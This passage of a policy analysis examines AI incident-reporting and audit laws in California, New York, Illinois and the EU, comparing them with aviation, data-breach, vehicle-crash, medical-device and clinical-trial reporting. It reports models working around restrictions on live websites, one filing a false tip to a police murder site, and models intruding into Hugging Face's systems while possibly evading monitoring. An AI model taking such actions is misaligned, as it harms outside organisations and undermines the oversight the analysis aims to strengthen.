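Anthropic's witness said that one of the models in the company's three cases was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with non-frontier models but doesn't require it. A smaller model can therefore cause harm that its developer would have to report only if a frontier model had caused it.

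The review of cybersecurity tests did not find every incident. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

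*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes one of these cases. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police site had marked the tip as spam, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

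The tip doesn't fit any of the four definitions. It injured nobody, and it misled the police, not Anthropic. Outsiders also can't tell whether Haiku is large enough to be a frontier model under the law, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how much computing power it used to train the model.

The table applies the July 2025 draft and the enacted law to these events. It considers only the kind of event and assumes that each model and developer was large enough for the law to cover.

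| Event | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Probably reportable, if loss of control damaged property | Not reportable, according to Cal OES; deception is arguable |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Reportable if loss of control damaged property | Probably not |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Probably not | No |

Even the wider draft would probably not have covered the false tip. Reports under it would have gone to the state attorney general, and developers would have had no general duty to tell an organisation that a model had entered its system. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, New York's Act creates no private right to sue, so such an organisation couldn't sue over a missing report either.

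### Near misses in aviation

The United States has collected reports of aviation near misses since the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's pilots.

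The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, took over the programme the following year and still runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in accounts of what went wrong. NASA's analysts can call them for more detail, then remove their names and add selected reports to a public database. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts people who can fix it.

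The FAA can't use these reports to punish the person who sent them, unless they involve an accident or a crime. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension. The system has received more than two million reports.

Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, and there was no comparison group of pilots without the reporting system. The evidence is therefore better on how to get candid reports than on how many accidents those reports prevent.

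Anonymity would be harder to preserve for frontier developers than for flight crews, because thousands of crews fly the same kind of aircraft, while perhaps only one company is running a particular AI test. An AI version of the aviation reporting system would need to publish the fault without describing the incident that revealed it, for example by warning every developer to check one kind of test environment. It would also need a recipient that staff trust more than a possible prosecutor. Cal OES can pass incident reports to other state agencies and to the federal government, and SB 53 doesn't promise leniency to a developer that reports its own mistake.

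SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a strange log while repairing a server might not qualify. According to the September analysis, the legislature removed contractors from the protection.

### Data breaches

California was also the first state with a data-breach law, which took effect in 2003. A company had to notify people if an unauthorised person had acquired their unencrypted personal data, or if the company reasonably believed so. This duty applied even if nobody had lost money. Other states then passed similar laws at different times, so researchers could measure the laws' effect.

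*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states with and without a disclosure law, using a difference-in-differences analysis of consumers' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%.

The effect is modest, and complaints are an imperfect measure of crime. A breach law could increase complaints by telling victims what had happened, in which case the study would understate the benefit. The laws might have worked because companies protected data better, or because the people they notified changed passwords and watched their bank accounts.

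Murciano-Goroff (2019) looked for the first effect in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, using the age of companies' web-server software as a sign of security spending, since old versions have more known flaws. The study found that the laws led companies to run only slightly newer software. Updating a server is only one part of security, so the result doesn't rule out larger investments in other parts.

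Two features of breach laws would transfer well to AI. First, breach laws require companies to tell the people affected, who can then protect themselves. A similar rule for AI would have covered Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police. Second, breach laws encourage encryption, because a company may not have to report the theft of encrypted files. An AI law could encourage independent monitoring in the same way, by exempting a test failure if the monitoring stopped the model before it reached anyone else's system.

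### Crashes of automated vehicles

The American rule for automated vehicles is closer to what an AI law would need, because it covers a new technology with few companies. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes that involved driverless systems or advanced driver assistance. A crash counted if the system had been active at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so handing control to the driver just before impact didn't exempt a company from reporting.

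Companies had to report serious crashes within a day, giving the vehicle, place, weather, road type, speed and injuries, as well as a written account. NHTSA publishes much of this information, although companies can claim that parts are confidential. Tesla has routinely withheld its written accounts, so readers can see the circumstances of its crashes but get little explanation of them.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025 to reduce paperwork and concentrate on more useful reports. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes. A driver-assistance crash is no longer reportable just because a vehicle needed towing, and minor driverless crashes count only if they cause more than $1,000 in property damage. The order still covers far smaller events than SB 53, under which property damage from an AI model isn't enough by itself to require a report unless it exceeds $1 billion.

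Fewer crashes qualify for reporting after June 2025, so a drop in reports would not show that the vehicles had become safer. Researchers can adjust for this by applying the new definition to the older reports, but only because those reports include details such as injuries and towing. With California's four fields, they often couldn't do the same if the AI definition changed.

The crash data also show that counts can mislead without a measure of use. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes in NHTSA's first release, in 2022. But Tesla had far more vehicles with driver assistance on the road than most rivals, and its cars could report crashes automatically, while some other companies had to wait for a customer to complain. The figures therefore couldn't establish whether Tesla's system was more dangerous per mile.

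A detailed form also does not guarantee a complete answer. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging. A question about what the vehicle did after impact would have made the dragging harder to leave out.

### Medical devices

Makers of medical devices must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. They must also report some near misses, namely malfunctions that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if they happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, but it is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

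The test for malfunctions would suit AI well. A developer whose model had broken into another company's systems would have to consider what could happen if it did so again, so it couldn't ignore the event just because the victim escaped serious harm. The test requires judgement, but so does the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk", and device makers have applied the malfunction test for decades.

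Medical device reporting has the opposite problem to SB 53's. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year, many of them incomplete. The agency warns that the reports can't establish how often a device fails, since nobody records how often doctors use it. Some reports also come late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) covers more than four million reports from 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers filed about 71% within 30 days and 9% after more than six months. For about 15%, missing or invalid dates made the delay impossible to calculate.

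Secrecy about incidents has also caused harm. For years the FDA let some manufacturers send summaries of well-known problems to a database that the public couldn't see. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (Jewett, 2019) found that in 2016 the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one contained nearly 10,000 malfunctions. A surgeon who checked only the public database would have badly underestimated the problem. The FDA ended the programme in 2019, made the old records public and later tightened its rules for staplers.

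### Causes, follow-up and a number to divide by

The table compares these systems with the state AI laws on the features that determine how useful a report is.

| System | Near misses | Causes | Count of use | Follow-up | Protection for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reports to NASA | Yes | Yes, from the person involved | No | Analysts call back and issue alerts | Strong |
| Data-breach notices | Yes, if data was exposed | Varies by state | No | Varies by state | Little |
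| Automated-vehicle crashes | No, but includes minor crashes | In written accounts, which may be secret | No | Investigations and recalls | Little |
| Medical devices | Yes, for dangerous malfunctions | Yes, if the manufacturer finds one | No | Further reports required if new facts emerge | A report is not an admission of fault |
| California and New York AI laws | Only some deception | Not required | No | Amended report is optional | Confidential, with no leniency for developers |

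None of these systems collects a count of use along with its reports, although researchers can sometimes get one elsewhere, such as the miles a driverless fleet has travelled. AI developers already have such counts in their logs. Anthropic's review gives a rate of:

3 / 141,000 ≈ 2 intrusions per 100,000 tests

With only three events, the uncertainty is large. If intrusions happen independently, the 95% range is about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000 tests. The choice of denominator matters even more. If only 3,000 of the tests had a route to the internet, the rate among those would be 1 in 1,000, and an engineer would need that figure to decide whether to run another such test. A report should therefore count the tests in which the failure could have happened.

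A low rate can also mean that the developer searched badly. If its search finds only half of all intrusions, three discoveries suggest about six in total. The developer should say how it searched and whether people checked a sample of the logs that its software had cleared.

### Two reports on the same attack

Suppose OpenAI had decided that the Hugging Face attack qualified as deception under SB 53. It could have met the law's requirements for the form with something like this invented report:

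> From 9 to 13 July 2026, during an internal evaluation, AI models gained unauthorised access to another company's systems. The incident qualifies for reporting because the models used deceptive techniques to avoid our monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. It involved internal use of the models. We have stopped the evaluation and are working with the other company.

An official could use this to open a file and call OpenAI, which is a reasonable purpose for a first report, but couldn't tell from it whether the same thing might happen at another developer that week. The next table gives an operational version, which includes facts that are already public and lists what else the company would have to state.

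| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models and setting | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, in a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards |
| Conduct | Entered Hugging Face's systems without permission; about 17,600 actions |
| Detection | Hugging Face noticed first; state when OpenAI learned of the attack and how |
| Harm | State which data and accounts the models reached, how investigators checked, and the cost of repairs |
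| Earlier warnings | OpenAI detected irregular activity in May; state who knew and why testing continued |
| Cause | State which safeguards should have stopped the models and why each failed; full details to the regulator only |
| Count of use | State how many comparable tests OpenAI ran and how many showed similar behaviour |
| Repairs | OpenAI stopped the tests and redesigned the environment; state the date of each repair and who tested it |
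| People notified | Hugging Face and any other affected services, with dates |

A company can't answer all of this in 72 hours, and if the law required it to, it would guess. The statutory form could remain the first report, with the longer one due after perhaps 30 days and an update required whenever the company learned something that changed an answer. The regulator could then tell other developers what caused the incident and how the company fixed it, without waiting for an annual summary.

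The entries on earlier warnings and repairs would provide information that voluntary disclosure left out. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access to investigate, but Mission Local reports that their work covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated the incident or fixed the problem.

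## Who checks the disclosures, and what happens when they are false

A precise statement is easier to disprove than a vague one, but someone has to check it and be able to punish false statements. Clinical trials are a good test of how well precise disclosure requirements work without enforcement, because American law imposes such requirements on trials but officials have hardly ever penalised anyone for failing to disclose.

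### Choosing the test before seeing the result

When researchers register a clinical trial, they state publicly which outcome they will use to judge the treatment. Otherwise they could measure many outcomes and emphasise whichever looked best. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one outcome. With 20 independent outcomes, the chance that it appears to help on at least one is:

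1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 0.40

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) found such a benefit. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so researchers could have reported nearly half of them as successes if they had been free to choose the outcome afterwards.

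The registered trials are the same ones that appeared from 2000 on, so anything else that changed around then could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found no change in how often trials used a placebo, but a shortage of effective new heart drugs could still be a cause. Many of these trials were also registered late, because the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. Large trials often find no benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 review of 120 very large trials, found that only 33 favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

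*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* provides more direct evidence that disclosure rules reduced misreporting. It covers trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after a 2007 disclosure law. Before the law, 29 trials had no positive result. Researchers left 10 of them unpublished and published 7 with a misleading interpretation. Only six trials after the law had no positive result, and researchers published all of them, one with a misleading interpretation.

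A frontier developer that sets its danger limit after seeing a model's score can choose a limit the model meets, just as a researcher with an unregistered trial can choose which outcome to emphasize after seeing the data. None of the state laws clearly requires a developer to name the tests and limits for a model before testing it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, OpenAI had no threshold for the ability in question.

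### A reporting deadline without fines

The 2007 law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the main data. People disagreed about which trials it covered until a detailed regulation settled the question in 2017. Officials can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for failing to comply.

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 40.9% on time and 63.8% at all, and on-time reporting had stopped improving in mid-2018. The US government's own trials had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time. DeVito and colleagues suggest that an apparent lack of enforcement may explain the low rates. At $10,000 a day per trial, fines for the 1,523 unreported trials could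 have totaled about $15 million a day.

Reporting may have improved a little since. Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) cites an FDA analysis that found 29.6% of eligible studies had no reported results, compared with 36.2% in 2019, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of trial. The FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers this spring. According to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, the agency had by then sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on the formal notices lists eight recipients and no fines. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency refused campaigners' petition to impose fines but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings.

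Sponsors reported results much more reliably when they sought FDA approval. Among the psychiatric and neurological trials that supported a drug's approval, the share with results on the registry rose from 10% before the law to 100% after it. For high-risk heart devices, it rose from 15% to 84%, according to *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials*. Other pressures for openness grew over the same years, so the law may not explain the whole increase. A company that needs an agency's approval has a reason to obey it even if the agency never issues fines, but American states have no such leverage over AI developers.

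Posted results also need checking. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy between the registry and the journal article in 74% of the trials they examined. They could find the discrepancies only because the trial researchers had reported exact results in both places.

### Attorneys general and the EU AI Office

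State enforcement depends on attorneys general, who can investigate and sue, as California's has done with OpenAI. None of the three state laws expressly lets officials test a model themselves, so an attorney general who doubts a developer's test result would probably have to rely on the company's records, its staff or outside researchers.

The EU's AI Office has stronger powers, such as evaluating models itself. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the Commission didn't name the recipients.

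Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information. This closes a gap in the state laws, where a developer can often leave an unfavorable result out of a summary without clearly breaking the law. If the AI Office asks for every result of a particular test, the company can't lawfully send only the favorable ones.

The Office may not have enough people to check the answers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff, about three for each of a dozen frontier developers. Still, on 11 September, after questions about OpenAI's incidents, a Commission spokesman said that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously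 mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent private auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The duty to publish a framework begins on the same date. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan.

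The auditor must be competent and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but needs no licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements, including whether it followed its own framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist yet for frontier AI.

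The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted text of anything the developer published with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. The Act gives the auditor no express right to interview staff or test a model.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The copy it sends to the state is redacted too. The Act exempts any unredacted report that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some. But it gives officials no express right to demand one, so the auditor may see evidence that neither the public nor the state sees.

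A developer that skips the audit or violates its own framework faces a fine, but the Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

### What an auditor can confirm

The auditor judges whether the developer kept its promises, not whether the promises were good enough. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that nobody can meaningfully audit a commitment such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company can keep without consulting anyone. The table applies the same reasoning to invented examples.

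| Promise in the framework | Evidence the auditor could examine | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "We apply appropriate safeguards" | A list of safeguards | Complied, unless there are none |
| "We review risks before release" | Minutes of a meeting | Complied, even if the meeting lasted five minutes |
| "We release a model only if at most 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed" | Test logs, the laboratory's records, the release decision | Complied or broke the promise |
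| "We release a model only if it scores below [redacted], a limit we set before testing" | The hidden limit, the date it was set, the test logs | Complied or broke the promise |

In the last case, the public never learns the limit, but an auditor still tests whether the developer kept an exact promise. An operational requirement can thus work without full publication, which weakens the argument that developers have to be vague to protect their secrets. Even with full access, though, an auditor can help only if the developer has set an exact limit and recorded it in writing with a date.

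Confidence in an audit should also depend on how deeply the auditor looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The costs are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Could detect | Would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks; questions to the model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
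| 2 | Months; internal records, staff interviews and repeats of some tests | Cherry-picked results; broken procedures in the areas examined | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years; any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; several independent teams and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

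Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 audits as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Some of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from more auditing, but they are frank about what the cheaper audits would miss. At level 1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value.

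The Illinois Act doesn't specify a level. An auditor could hardly assess a company's internal controls just by querying a model for three weeks, so the Act seems to call for something closer to level 2. But it sets no minimum amount of work, and a developer could look for an auditor who interprets the task narrowly. A level 2 audit could also cost about as much as the maximum fine for a first failure to hire an auditor, although later fines are higher and a missing audit would be obvious.

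Audits can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and safeguards. They want periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, and separate reviews triggered by new releases or serious incidents. An annual audit under the Illinois Act could confirm that a developer followed its release procedure in March, but readers in December would learn little from it about the model then on sale.

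### Auditors who depend on the firms they check

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must hire private auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there with the state regulator and 473 plants.

Under the normal system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants typically paid less than a proper audit cost, which suggests that some auditors skipped measurements. When an independent agency repeated the measurements, it found that 29% of audits had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit.

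For a random half of the plants, the researchers changed four things:

- A random draw decided which auditor the plant had to use.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new terms were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Auditors who worked in both groups at once reported more truthfully under the new terms, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

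The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most research on disclosure laws, and the researchers traced the effect from more truthful reports to cleaner plants. They couldn't tell which of the four changes mattered most. The regulator already punished plants for serious violations, and more honest audits might have achieved less without that threat.

Illinois has adopted none of the four changes. It bans tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, which removes the most direct incentive to favor the developer, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields a client who provides more than 10–15% of an audit firm's fees may count as a threat to its independence. A firm that audited only frontier developers, and earned the same fees from each, would need at least seven clients to keep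 each below 15%, and only about a dozen such developers exist worldwide. Many qualified experts also own shares in the companies they would audit.

Illinois could copy the Gujarat system fairly easily. The Act already makes large developers pay part of the state's cost of administering it, so the state could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. A second laboratory could then repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests.

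### Employees who know that a disclosure is false

An employee may know that a test never took place, which an auditor who sees only a sample of the company's records could miss. SB 53 protects employees who report that a developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. But it covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and only reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, so it does not protect an employee who tells a journalist or an outside evaluator.

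The danger also has to be catastrophic. SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who reports a lawful practice that could kill ten people, because ten deaths fall well below its threshold for catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report illegal conduct to officials or managers, but it may not cover reports of dangerous practices that are legal.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows why the list of protected recipients matters. OpenAI said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

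The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni, who worked with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also wrote that they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

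OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company can have good reason to restrict what its staff send to an outside evaluator, even one it invited. But if the researchers' account is accurate, SB 53 would probably not have protected their conversations with METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. Staff at other developers may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

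Illinois's audit has the same gap, because the Act's whistleblower section lists much the same recipients as SB 53 and omits the auditor. An engineer who tells the auditor that the test logs are incomplete would need protection from another law. Illinois did extend its general whistleblower law to cover good-faith reports that a developer has violated the Act. In Europe, the AI Office has launched its own whistleblower tool, which lets staff report directly to officials who can demand the missing logs.

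### Proposals for stronger checks

Companies and legislators have proposed several ways to go further. They disagree mainly about who should choose the checkers and what should follow a bad finding. NetChoice and other technology trade groups opposed Illinois's audit requirement as premature, because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or safety standards. The NYU Stern Center replied that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and the requirement would create demand for auditors. The law firm Skadden suggests that developers consider a trial audit before 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

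A deadline will probably attract auditors, but the first audits could be poor, and a weak audit that clears a developer may be worse than none. Brundage and colleagues would address this with accreditation and an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The NYU Stern Center wants other states to set standards for the content of frameworks as well, which would give auditors something firmer to check against than the developer's own wording.

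In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in 2025 as a voluntary scheme in which state-approved private bodies would have certified AI models. Certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Developers would therefore have had a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. In August 2026, OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53.

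Anthropic has circulated a federal bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The court requirement would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, and the lack of licensing would let more evaluators start work quickly. But a regulator could not penalise an evaluator by revoking its licence, and may find it very hard to prove that a catastrophe is imminent when the developer holds most of the evidence.

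The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The Illinois Act lets developers follow a federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A federal law that overrode the Act could remove that condition, possibly before any developer had its first audit.
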